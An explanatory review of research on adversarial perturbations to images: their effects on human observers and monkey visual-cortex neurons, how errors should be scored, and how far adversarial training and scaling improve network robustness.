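Researchers can't compute a person's gradient, so they use a network's gradient to search for changes to test on people. They find a change that fools one or more networks, then show the altered picture to people, or to monkeys with electrodes in their visual cortex. As with the altered panda, an unchanged answer proves little, because the changes that fool a network may not be the ones that would fool the viewer. If people's answers do change, they have made an error only if the altered picture still shows what it showed before.

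### Brief displays and flipped perturbations

People who have enough time to look at a photograph of a cat almost always identify it correctly, so a weak influence on their answers would be hard to measure. Elsayed and colleagues therefore showed each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns. Their 38 participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

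The perturbations pushed each picture towards the other category in its pair. Elsayed and colleagues designed them to fool ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also put a layer in front of each network that blurred the edges of the picture, as the eye does, so that the perturbations couldn't rely on detail that people can't see. Each colour value could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, enough for people to notice.

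People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals, but any added noise makes a picture harder to recognise in a sixteenth of a second. To check whether noise alone explained the mistakes, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. If a perturbation fades the outline of a cat's ears and darkens its muzzle, the flipped version falls on the paws and the carpet instead. It is just as large and detailed, but it no longer lines up with the cat's features.

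Both kinds of perturbation were tested on two networks that had not been used to design them. The flipped perturbations changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more mistakes with the upright ones, although the difference for spiders and snakes was of borderline statistical significance. Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and number of people, in which error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones.

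An upright perturbation may increase errors by hiding the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, so that people guess more often, rather than by making the cat look like a dog. Testing a flipped version of the perturbation doesn't rule this out. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the test on cats and dogs without a time limit, people still got 13.5% of the upright versions wrong, compared with 8.9% of the flipped ones. The researchers accept that hidden detail may explain part of the effect.

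Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations do more than hide detail by giving people a choice between two wrong answers. They perturbed a picture of, for example, an airplane towards "cat" or "dog", and people had to choose one of the two. If the perturbation only hid detail, the answers would split evenly. In all three category pairs, people chose the category the perturbation was aimed at more than half the time. They also answered faster in the pairs where the effect was stronger. So perturbations designed using neural networks can bias people towards a particular category, at least when the change is visible and people see the image very briefly.

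### Unlimited viewing of nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the limit on viewing time and made the changes much smaller, with a maximum of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels in any colour value. Participants saw two differently perturbed versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Since both versions showed the same thing, the obvious content of the photograph couldn't decide the answer.

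They ran this in three forms, with nearly 400 people each:

- Both versions showed a cat, one perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one.
- Both versions showed something else, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other carrying the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- Both versions showed something else, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one.

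Cats were one of several target categories, and in every form and for every category, people favoured the version the networks favoured. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, the preference was 3 to 5 percentage points above an even split when both versions belonged to the category, and 5 to 7 points above in the other two forms. The preference grew with the size of the perturbation.

Veerabadran and colleagues found that the upright perturbations looked more distorted than the flipped ones, so people in the flipped control might simply have picked the stranger picture. The version with two targets rules this out, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question. A general preference for distortion, sharpness or contrast would have produced the same choice both times. However, the question sounds absurd, since people may have to decide which of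 two omelettes looks more like a cat.

With changes of at most 2 levels, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time in this form of the task. A network that was not used to design the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If we assume that an observer follows the perturbation on some trials and guesses at random on the rest, people followed it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. The human effect is statistically solid because hundreds of people made many choices, but it would be too small for any one person to notice in everyday life.

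When people chose between perturbations made with a vision transformer and with a convolutional network, they judged the transformer's version more like the target 60% to 63% of the time. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences correlated with the strength of those edges. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

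This shows that people and networks are sensitive to the same perturbations, which is a weaker finding than that they make the same errors. Neither version of the omelette picture shows a cat, so people can't be wrong about which one looks more like a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues instead asked people to name single pictures, people made relatively few errors, even with perturbations of 16 levels.

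### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The results seem very different when a robust network generates the perturbations. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of one network. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds with no pattern afterwards, and offered nine answers: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They corrected the results for lapses by measuring how often each person pressed a wrong button on pictures of plain circles and triangles.

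The experiment limited the L2 size of the perturbation instead of the change to any single value. With perturbations of size 30, designed on a network trained to resist changes of size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations were designed to target a particular category, such as turning a dog into a crab, people chose that category 60% of the time. Guessing would give about 11%, and someone who reported the original picture would almost never choose the target. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect on people.

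A perturbation of size 30, spread over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 photograph, changes each value by about 20 brightness levels. Random changes of that size look like moderate static, and people still recognise the objects. The perturbation is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130.

Gaziv and colleagues also blended the original with a photograph from the target category, moving it a distance of 30 along the straight line between the two. People chose the target no more often than they did for unaltered pictures. Blending reached a 10% success rate only at a size of about 47, whereas changes made using the best robust network reached it at about 9. So the direction of a change matters a great deal for people, as it does for networks.

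The table gives the perturbation sizes from the human experiments on one scale, for a 224×224 image. Where the researchers limited the change to each pixel value, the sizes are upper limits.

| Perturbation | Change per colour value, in levels | L2 size | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest used by Veerabadran and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 52% of choices between two versions follow it |
| Largest used by Veerabadran and colleagues | 16 | 24 | Few errors in naming a single picture |
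| Random change, Gaziv and colleagues | 20 | 30 | Answers stay stable |
| Designed on a standard network, Gaziv and colleagues | 20 | 30 | Almost none |
| Designed on a robust network, Gaziv and colleagues | 20 | 30 | About 90% of answers change |
| Designed on ten networks for brief displays, Elsayed and colleagues | 32 | 49 | More errors than with the flipped version |

The brief-display perturbations were the largest in the table, and people had less than a third as long to view the images, yet these perturbations disrupted perception far less than those from the robust network. The network used to design a perturbation evidently matters more than the perturbation's size or the viewing time. When Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, the effect stayed about the same.

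Adversarial training probably matters because it stops a network from relying on predictive textures that mean nothing to people. The search for a perturbation then has to change larger structures, which are often the ones people use. Gaziv and colleagues describe inventive combinations of recognisable features from two categories in one picture when the search targets both together.

The effect didn't depend much on the starting picture. The success rate for a chosen category was 55% with arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media and 70% with random noise, although for some categories the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing. The same disruption still required about twice as large a change to the picture for people as for another robust network of the same kind.

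Gaziv and colleagues call the perturbations "wormholes" between categories. They regard their figures as lower limits, because a better model of human vision might find smaller perturbations that work. But a size of 30 is about five times the usual ImageNet benchmark's L2 limit of about 6, and standard networks fail on nearly every picture within that limit. Even with the best guide network, perturbations had to reach a size of 9 before one in ten of people's answers moved to the chosen category.

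### Single neurons in the monkey's visual cortex

Experiments on monkeys can look for a neural response to a perturbation before it affects a decision. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. Each of their 21 recording sites picked up the combined firing of neurons around one electrode.

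They defined a site's sensitivity at perturbation size ε as

average over images of [ max over δ of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ,

where r is the site's firing rate, δ is any perturbation with an L2 size of at most ε, and σ is the standard deviation of the site's response across ordinary photographs. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons, which fire in spikes per second, with the units of a network, whose outputs have no natural scale.

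The difficulty is finding the maximum. Guo and colleagues worked in a loop over six days:

1. They fitted an adversarially trained network to predict the firing at each site.
2. They used its gradient to design perturbed pictures that should raise or lower that firing as much as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures for 100 milliseconds each, in random order, and counted the spikes.
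4. They retrained the model on the new recordings and started again with new photographs.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units in the corresponding layer of a standard network, which fits the usual belief that primate vision is more robust. But the sites were slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks.

Both comparisons use a lower bound on the monkey's sensitivity. If the best possible perturbation would change a site's firing by 40 spikes per second, but the one Guo and colleagues found with their imperfect model changes it by 25, they record 25. For the network units, they could compute the gradient exactly, and they kept the best of 100 searches. Their averaging also errs on the low side for the monkey. If the model predicted a rise and the firing fell by 5, they counted the change as −5, not 5.

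Between the second day and the sixth, the change in firing produced by perturbations of size 1 grew 2.7 times, which suggests that the loop had not yet found the most effective perturbations. A better search could only make the neurons look more sensitive, so the lower bound strengthens the comparison with robust networks but weakens the one with the standard network, where the true gap may be less than tenfold.

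The neurons responded to perturbations of size 1, which is smaller than the change from turning a single black pixel white (1.73). Guo and colleagues asked 50 people to say whether two pictures shown one after the other were identical. With perturbations of size 1, people were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They were right 97.4% of the time when the two pictures were completely different, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

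Slightly larger changes could override a site's category preferences. A perturbation of size 2.5 made one site that normally responded weakly to dogs fire as strongly to a dog as to its preferred categories. Across 17 sites, the average size needed was 4.0. At size 10, the sites fired at an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the unaltered pictures they preferred. But the altered dogs usually didn't look like members of the preferred category.

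A neuron can change its response this much without any change in what the animal sees. Suppose that the brain tells cats from dogs by averaging 1,000 neurons, each of which fires one standard deviation more to cats. A perturbation that raises one neuron's firing by four standard deviations moves the average by only 0.004 standard deviations, while the average differs by 1 standard deviation between cats and dogs. To change the decision, a perturbation has to shift many neurons at once toward the wrong animal, which could require a much larger change to the picture.

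Guo and colleagues leave two explanations open. Primate recognition may be less robust than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining signals from many neurons. We can't tell which is right by comparing the brain with robust networks. Attackers can still change the decisions of those networks, whose units are about as sensitive as the neurons, but a brain may use its neurons' signals differently.

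### Steering several neurons at once

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, moved from single neurons towards populations. In six experiments on three monkeys, they recorded from about ten sites at a time in the inferior temporal cortex and tried to change the whole group's activity in a chosen way, for example by raising the firing at one site without changing it at the others. On one day they fitted an adversarially trained network to the sites, and on the next they tested pictures that the network had helped to design.

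The researchers measured the push in units of each site's normal variation, where the full natural range is about four units. The push averaged 2.7 units in the chosen direction, about 2.6 times the unwanted change in other directions. One site normally fired between 54 and 294 spikes per second, but its average rate rose to 514 when the researchers targeted it. They could also make the pattern of changes across eleven sets of pictures form the MIT logo.

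Each photograph needed its own perturbation. The model predicted that adding any one fixed pattern to every picture would have no overall effect. The model also predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed, so it is still an imperfect model of their neurons.

Gaziv and colleagues looked at the pictures themselves and judged the changes nearly imperceptible, but they didn't ask the monkeys to report anything. They suggest that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to the same perception. If so, a perturbation could drive ten sites to unusual levels of activity while the animal still sees the same dog. Ten sites are also very few in an area with roughly ten million neurons, so the experiment can't show what happens when a perturbation targets the directions in neural activity that a decision depends on.

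Adversarially trained networks are also better models of the brain in other tests. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard and an adversarially trained network to neurons in face-selective areas of two monkeys. Both networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to create eleven versions of each of ten photographs, designed to raise or lower the neurons' firing step by step.

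In the first monkey, the correlation between the intended and actual firing was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308, respectively. The robust network's pictures emphasised the outlines of faces, while those from the standard network emphasised local textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made pictures for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted weak firing. Only the robust network's predictions agreed with the recordings.

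Two models can predict a neuron's responses equally well but differ greatly as guides to controlling them. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain why with a simple linear model in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Suppose a neuron's true response is x₁, the strength of a coarse pattern in the image, but the fitted model computes x₁ + 5x₂, where x₂ is the strength of some fine detail. If x₂ is typically 0.01 in photographs, the mistaken weight typically puts the predictions off by only 0.05.

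But someone who uses the model to design a picture will follow its weights and change x₂ five times as much as x₁. A change of length 1 then moves x₁ by 0.2. The model predicts that the response will rise by 5.1, but it rises by only 0.2. Photographs hardly test the weight on x₂, so they can't correct it.

The same mechanism may explain why perturbations from standard networks barely affect people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that models of the brain built on standard networks change their predictions under even the smallest perturbations tested, while those built on adversarially trained networks are considerably more stable. A search guided by a standard network mostly alters detail that brains may not use. People's weak response to the resulting perturbations is therefore poor evidence that no other small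 perturbation would cause them to make errors.

Researchers have connected neurons to people's answers only with large changes to images. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues trained a model of face-selective neurons in monkeys and used it to alter pictures, such as human faces, so that the predicted response matched the response to another category. Both the monkeys' neurons and human participants responded as the model predicted. The changes had L2 sizes from 21.4 to 43, and according to Guo and colleagues, all of them were clearly visible. The experiments with barely visible changes recorded the monkeys' neurons but not their decisions.

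### When a changed answer is a mistake

The strongest result on people is the 90% in the 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, which counted an answer as wrong when it differed from the original picture's label. This rule has the advantage that nobody can adjust it afterwards. It also works well for standard networks, because changing a picture of a cat by one or two brightness levels can't turn it into a picture of a dog.

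Counting errors against the original label becomes unreliable when perturbations are large. If a photograph of a cat is replaced entirely with a photograph of a dog, the original label is still "cat", so anyone who answers "dog" is marked wrong. An L2 size of 30 is too small for that, but it is enough to replace about 5.3% of one picture's area with part of another, since two photographs typically differ by 130 and √0.053 × 130 ≈ 30. In a 224×224 picture, that is a patch of 52×52 pixels, which is larger than a whole CIFAR-10 photograph.

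Tramèr and colleagues turned an image of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple with a change of size 19. Guo and colleagues cite this work to argue that, above a size of about 20, anybody can change people's answers by pasting in another object. They raise this objection to the brief-display experiment, but it applies equally to changes of size 30. The comparisons with random noise and blended photographs show that most changes of that size are harmless, but they don't answer the objection. The particular change found using a robust network could still turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a crab, and then "crab" would be a reasonable answer.

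An alternative is to treat a person's answer after a longer look as correct. Elsayed and colleagues rely on this when they ask whether they fooled people or changed the true category. They argue that a person with no time limit would generally still give the original answer, so the answers after 63 milliseconds were mistakes. This seems fair for most of their pictures, but some of the altered ones remained difficult, since 13.5% of answers were wrong in the cat and dog test with no time limit.

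However, a longer look can reveal only the mistakes that people correct when given more time. If people still see a crab after a minute, this standard counts "crab" as the right answer, so no perturbation could fool someone with enough time. It would also count people as right about lasting illusions such as the Müller-Lyer lines, where they need a ruler to discover their mistake.

The effect that Gaziv and colleagues found persisted at viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds, so it is unlike the mistakes people make in a hurried glimpse. But it doesn't show what people would say after inspecting the image properly, and either answer would raise a problem. If they went back to "cat", their earlier answers would be errors of haste. If they still said "crab", their answers would be wrong according to the original label but right according to what people see on a longer look.

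The best available check on what a photograph shows is the object that was in front of the camera. People can misidentify that object, even when they all agree and have looked for a long time. For example, they might all mistake an insect that looks exactly like a leaf for a leaf. Elsayed and colleagues similarly point out that whether a number is prime has a definite answer, however badly people guess in a hurry.

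This standard works when the object itself is altered. An orange with a misleading texture printed on it is still an orange, and people can check by picking it up. A perturbation added to an image file is different, because the altered picture is no longer a photograph of any ordinary scene. If the correct answer depends only on which photograph the file came from, the standard is just the original label, and a picture of a cat would still count as a cat after someone had painted over every pixel.

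A better question is which kind of object would most probably have produced the altered picture. That question has an answer even if nobody took the photograph, and people can get it wrong. But nobody knows the probabilities for natural photographs, so in practice researchers would have to ask people what the picture looks like. They would then be using human judgment to check human judgment, which is the difficulty they were trying to avoid.

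The choice of standard matters less as the perturbation shrinks. A change of 2 levels is too small to draw a crab into a picture, so the original label, what people see after a longer look, and the object photographed should nearly always agree. Changes this small make standard networks misclassify almost every image. In people, the measured effect is a 52% preference for one of two versions of a picture, which isn't an error by any of the three standards.

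An experimenter could avoid the difficulty at larger sizes by inventing the categories and generating images with known probabilities, like those of Richardson and Weiss. Once people had learned to sort these images, a search could look for changes that reverse their answers while the calculated probabilities still favour the original category. Those answers would be wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on human perception. But people would have had much less practice with these categories than with cats and dogs, so the experiment might overstate how easily such changes fool them about familiar things.

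## How far better training removes the errors

If standard networks are easy to fool because of how engineers currently train them, better training should remove the weakness. Since 2017, better training has removed much of it for small photographs, but each further gain requires far more computing, and the resulting networks still classify many more unusual images differently from how people do.

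### What Yudkowsky and Christiano expected

AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about how far training could remove these errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes the exchange. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever the network learns. He meant inputs that look typical but that the network gets wrong, and that a powerful enough search can find. He thought engineers couldn't remove them "just by using more computing power", at least not with any amount they could realistically get.

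Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to correctly classify every small perturbation of a photograph rather than just most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

Resisting perturbations takes more capacity, as a small example shows. Suppose that two cats lie at the points (0, 0.1) and (2, 0.1) and two dogs at (1, −0.1) and (3, −0.1). A horizontal line at height 0 separates them. If an attacker can move each point by up to 0.4 in each direction, the classifier must correctly label every point in a square 0.8 wide around each animal. The squares don't overlap, but no straight line separates the cats' squares from the dogs', because part of the first dog's square lies between the two cat squares. The boundary has to bend around the squares, so a learner limited to straight lines can't produce it.

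Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions would both be right if removing the errors took a finite but impractical amount of computing. Christiano set no limit on capacity and data, while Yudkowsky was talking about what engineers could do with the resources realistically available to them.

Zack Davis published *Ironing Out the Squiggles* in April 2024, when there was more evidence. Davis, who described himself as inexpert, thought it might still be too early to decide but leaned towards Christiano's view. One reason was that perturbations designed on robust networks also sway people. Another was the digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. Fooling it required changes that people understand, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4.

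Several readers disagreed in the discussion under the essay. One thought that adversarial training was "merely patching symptoms", because it teaches a network to give less weight to certain features without giving it a sensible way to handle conflicting evidence. When an object's outline suggests one category and its fine detail another, a network should be unsure, but it often gives a confident answer. Another reader replied that very large networks rely much less on fine detail. When shape and texture conflict, one large vision transformer classifies by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The first reader wondered whether size had caused this or engineers had deliberately trained for it.

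The same critic pointed out that adversarial training needs a list of permitted changes and a correct label for every altered input. For small changes to photographs, engineers keep the original label. For larger changes, people would have to supply the labels, which is slow, and some of the altered inputs may fool them too.

Another objection was that some categories may have no smooth boundary to learn. For example, whether a business plan will make a profit might depend so intricately on tiny details that every plan lies close to one with the opposite result. Davis answered that a boundary doesn't have to be smooth for a learner to find it. The objection has little force for photographs, because slight changes to a photograph hardly change how people classify it.

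### From 44% to 74%

Adversarial training had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.71% as of April 2026, the highest figure on the RobustBench leaderboard for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The table lists the main steps toward that result.

| Year | What was new | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Standard network, for comparison | 94.8% | 0.0% |
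| 2017 | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances accuracy against robustness | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | A larger network with extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

More data clearly helped, as Christiano had guessed. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed two networks of the same design from one team. The one trained on extra photographs reached 65.9% robust accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the one trained without them.

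Accuracy on unaltered photographs rose along with robustness. The best robust network now classifies them almost as accurately as the standard network in the table, although the best standard networks get nearly all of them right.

Progress has slowed, however. The best score rose by 22 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, by 8 between 2020 and 2024, and not at all in the next two years. Scores are also lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the highest score on RobustBench is 42.7%.

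Some apparent gains disappeared under better attacks. Croce and colleagues accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, since AutoAttack can miss weaknesses. One team modified the record-holding network after training, which raised its AutoAttack score to 75.28%. A stronger attack then lowered the score to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%. Another defence, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a stronger attack. The record of 73.71% is also only an upper bound, although no attack has lowered it so far.

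### The price of further progress

The record belongs to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who also estimated how far the same methods could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Then they fitted the results with a formula for the loss under attack,

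L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Because the generators that made the images differed in quality, Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on image quality, which allowed them to estimate the result for perfect synthetic images.

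The formula implied that ten times as much computing power should go with about three times as many weights and three times as many images. Earlier record holders had made their networks too large for their data. A network of 79 million weights reached 71.6% with the same amount of computing as an earlier network of 267 million weights, which had reached 70.7%.

Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing. They estimated that humans perform at about the same level, and that reaching it would take a network about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their best network had taken a little over 10^21 operations. Adversarial training requires so much computation partly because the search for perturbations makes each step take about nine times as much as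 an ordinary one.

A forecast that goes hundreds of millions of times beyond the data could easily be wrong. It also covers only one family of convolutional networks trained in one way, so a better method could have a different curve. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will need better algorithms and designs. Still, the results fit both sides of the 2018 disagreement. Robustness keeps rising with capacity and data, as Christiano expected, but with current methods, removing the remaining errors would take far more resources than engineers could obtain, as Yudkowsky argued.

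### Altered images that people also get wrong

A ceiling below 100% would be odd if people could classify all of the altered images, so Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether they can. They used the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which their network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an AI model that can process images, classified the altered versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals.

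The people gave the original label for only about 64% of the altered images, and each of them did at least 21% worse on these than on the originals. If they had been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, they would have averaged 90.46% on the whole set. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. On 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong category, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of a different object. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

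Part of the network's shortfall therefore comes from the measure, which counts the original label as correct even when the attack has changed what people see in the image. To score 100%, a network would have to disagree with people about such images, as the digit network with the mathematical guarantee did.

This fault hardly matters for standard networks, but attacks that fool a robust network more often change what people see as well, so the measure unfairly counts a larger share of failures as networks improve. *Beyond Accuracy* mentions a related complaint, that AutoAttack alters images so much that the changes are easy to detect.

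Most of the shortfall still comes from the network's own errors. The record network fell short of 100% by 26.3 percentage points. Invalid images account for 7.3 of those points, and the other 19.0 come from images on which at least some viewers recognised the original category. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people.

The human figures are rough because they come from only three members of a research team, and nobody tested those three on the 7,371 images they supposedly got right. The attack also targeted the network, and one aimed at the people might have fooled them far more often, so 90.46% is not their robust accuracy. The close match between this figure and the predicted ceiling of 90% may be partly luck, because an attack on a different network would have made different changes and perhaps produced fewer or more invalid images.

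### What resisting one kind of change implies about others

A robust accuracy of 73.71% applies to one size and one type of change, and it guarantees little beyond that. A network that is right for every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 is also right for every L2 change of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, because no single value can change by more than the L2 length of the whole change. With a larger L2 change, an attacker can exceed the L-infinity limit by putting all of it into one value. The usual L2 benchmark allows changes of up to 0.5, about sixteen times as large.

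Conversely, a network that classifies an image correctly under every L2 change of up to 0.5 is guaranteed to resist L-infinity changes only up to 2.3/255, because an L-infinity attacker can alter all 3,072 values at once. Neither kind of robustness guarantees resistance to a small patch of arbitrary colours, a rotation or a change of lighting. *Auto-ART* (2026) recommends testing networks with several measures of the size of a change, because a single measure can hide their worst failures.

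Larger changes of the same type are also much harder to resist. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for a fairly small network design with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 47.0% at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, while guessing would give 10%. Some of this drop is unavoidable. People already failed on hundreds of Bartoldson and colleagues' images at 8/255, so a good deal of the drop at 32/255 probably comes from images that no longer show their original subject.

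Adversarial training does more than treat a symptom, because it also affects a network's answers to other inputs. Salvatore and colleagues found that their more robust networks accepted a narrower range of images. But Borji could still turn photographs into something like coloured noise without changing an adversarially trained network's answers.

### Images that a network can't tell apart

Borji's pictures are closely related to model metamers, which are images that differ from a photograph but produce the same response inside a network. A layer that only adds two values, for example, gives the same output for 3 and 1 as for 1 and 3. The term comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same, such as a pure yellow light and the right mixture of red and green.

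Researchers can make a metamer in a few steps:

1. They give the network a photograph and record the activity in one of its layers.
2. They start a new image from random noise.
3. They use the gradient to change this image until the layer's activity matches the recording.
4. They ask people what the new image shows.

An adversarial perturbation shows that a network responds to something people miss, and a metamer tests for the opposite fault. A metamer is an image generated to produce nearly the same response in the network as an original image. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should see the same object in both images. If they can't recognize the object in the metamer, the network has discarded information that people use.

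Feather and colleagues used this method in 2023. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among the evidence that adversarial training can bring networks closer to biological vision. It also highlights their finding that how well people recognised one network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks did. When people could not recognise a metamer, other networks usually failed too. Much of what each network ignores is evidently specific to that network, which counts against all classifiers sharing the same blind spots.

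### Robust networks that disagree with each other

Reznik and colleagues compared the boundaries of robust networks with those of people by looking for images on which two robust networks confidently disagree. On any such image, at least one of the two must disagree with people. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, with robust accuracies from 42% to 62% at 4/255.

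Earlier researchers had searched for such images by changing pixels directly, on digits and CIFAR-10. People tended to agree with the robust network when it was compared with a standard one, but they often couldn't recognise anything in the images used to compare two robust networks. Reznik and colleagues avoided this by searching with BigGAN, a program that turns random numbers and a chosen category into a picture. Its pictures aren't always realistic, but they contain shapes that look like objects.

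For each search, they picked two networks and gave each a different target category, say "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. They then adjusted BigGAN's inputs to minimise

−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. If both are 0.99, the total is 0.02. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 4.6, so the search succeeds only when both networks are confident. There were six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories. Reznik and colleagues ran at least eight searches for every combination and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, which gave them 1,008 images.

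Sixty people then each sorted 168 images into the two categories, with no time limit. Ten people judged each image. The table shows how often different predictions matched a person's answer.

| Prediction | Images | Match with a person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four networks | Made against that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
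| One of the four networks | Made against two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on average | All | 67.3% |
| One other person, on average | All | 81.3% |

The networks' results in the first row look like random guessing, even though people mostly agreed with each other. When all ten people gave the same answer, the networks matched it only 45% to 55% of the time.

The way the researchers chose the images explains much of this. The two target networks disagree on every image and people choose between only two answers, so each answer matches exactly one of the two networks. The average match over all four networks therefore has to be about 50%, and would be even if the networks agreed with people on nearly every possible picture and the search had found the few exceptions.

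But an individual network could have done much better. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose answers followed one of the four networks, with a realistic amount of variation. That network then matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers, and the other three matched fewer. No network came close to this with real people, so none of the four has the same boundaries as people. Because the images were selected for disagreement, the 50% doesn't show how often networks and people differ on other images.

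The comparison is also unequal, because nobody searched for images on which two particular people disagree. As Reznik and colleagues acknowledge, each person may make their own errors that experimenters have no practical way to find. If experimenters could search for images that divide two people in the same way, each person would also appear to be guessing on them.

The 17 further networks give a fairer comparison, because the search targeted neither them nor the people. Reznik and colleagues took them from RobustBench and left out close relatives of the original four. These networks matched a person's answer 67.3% of the time on average, and the best of them did so 73.2% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks' average gain over chance was a little more than half that of another person. The networks agreed with each other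 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people.

Even this gap of 14 percentage points applies only to unusual pictures. Each was in the set because at least one robust network confidently classified it differently from people, and similar networks may well share some of those mistakes. The gap would probably be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

Within this group, the more robust networks weren't noticeably closer to people. This is weak evidence, because the group had only 17 networks, all among the most robust. The study also included no standard networks, so it can't show how much adversarial training helped.

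Reznik and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that adversarial training gives no direct guidance about where boundaries should lie beyond a small distance from each training photograph. The BigGAN pictures lie farther away than that, but people still have fairly consistent opinions about them. A network can therefore fully meet its training objective and still place its boundaries differently from people.

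Training generative classifiers might supply the missing guidance. A generative classifier learns how likely an image is to occur in each category, as the best possible classifier in Richardson and Weiss's tests does, whereas an ordinary, discriminative network learns only to tell the categories apart. According to Reznik and colleagues, earlier tests on digits and CIFAR-10 found that classifiers with a generative part predicted people's answers better than purely discriminative ones. Nobody has yet tested whether this holds for a collection as varied as ImageNet.
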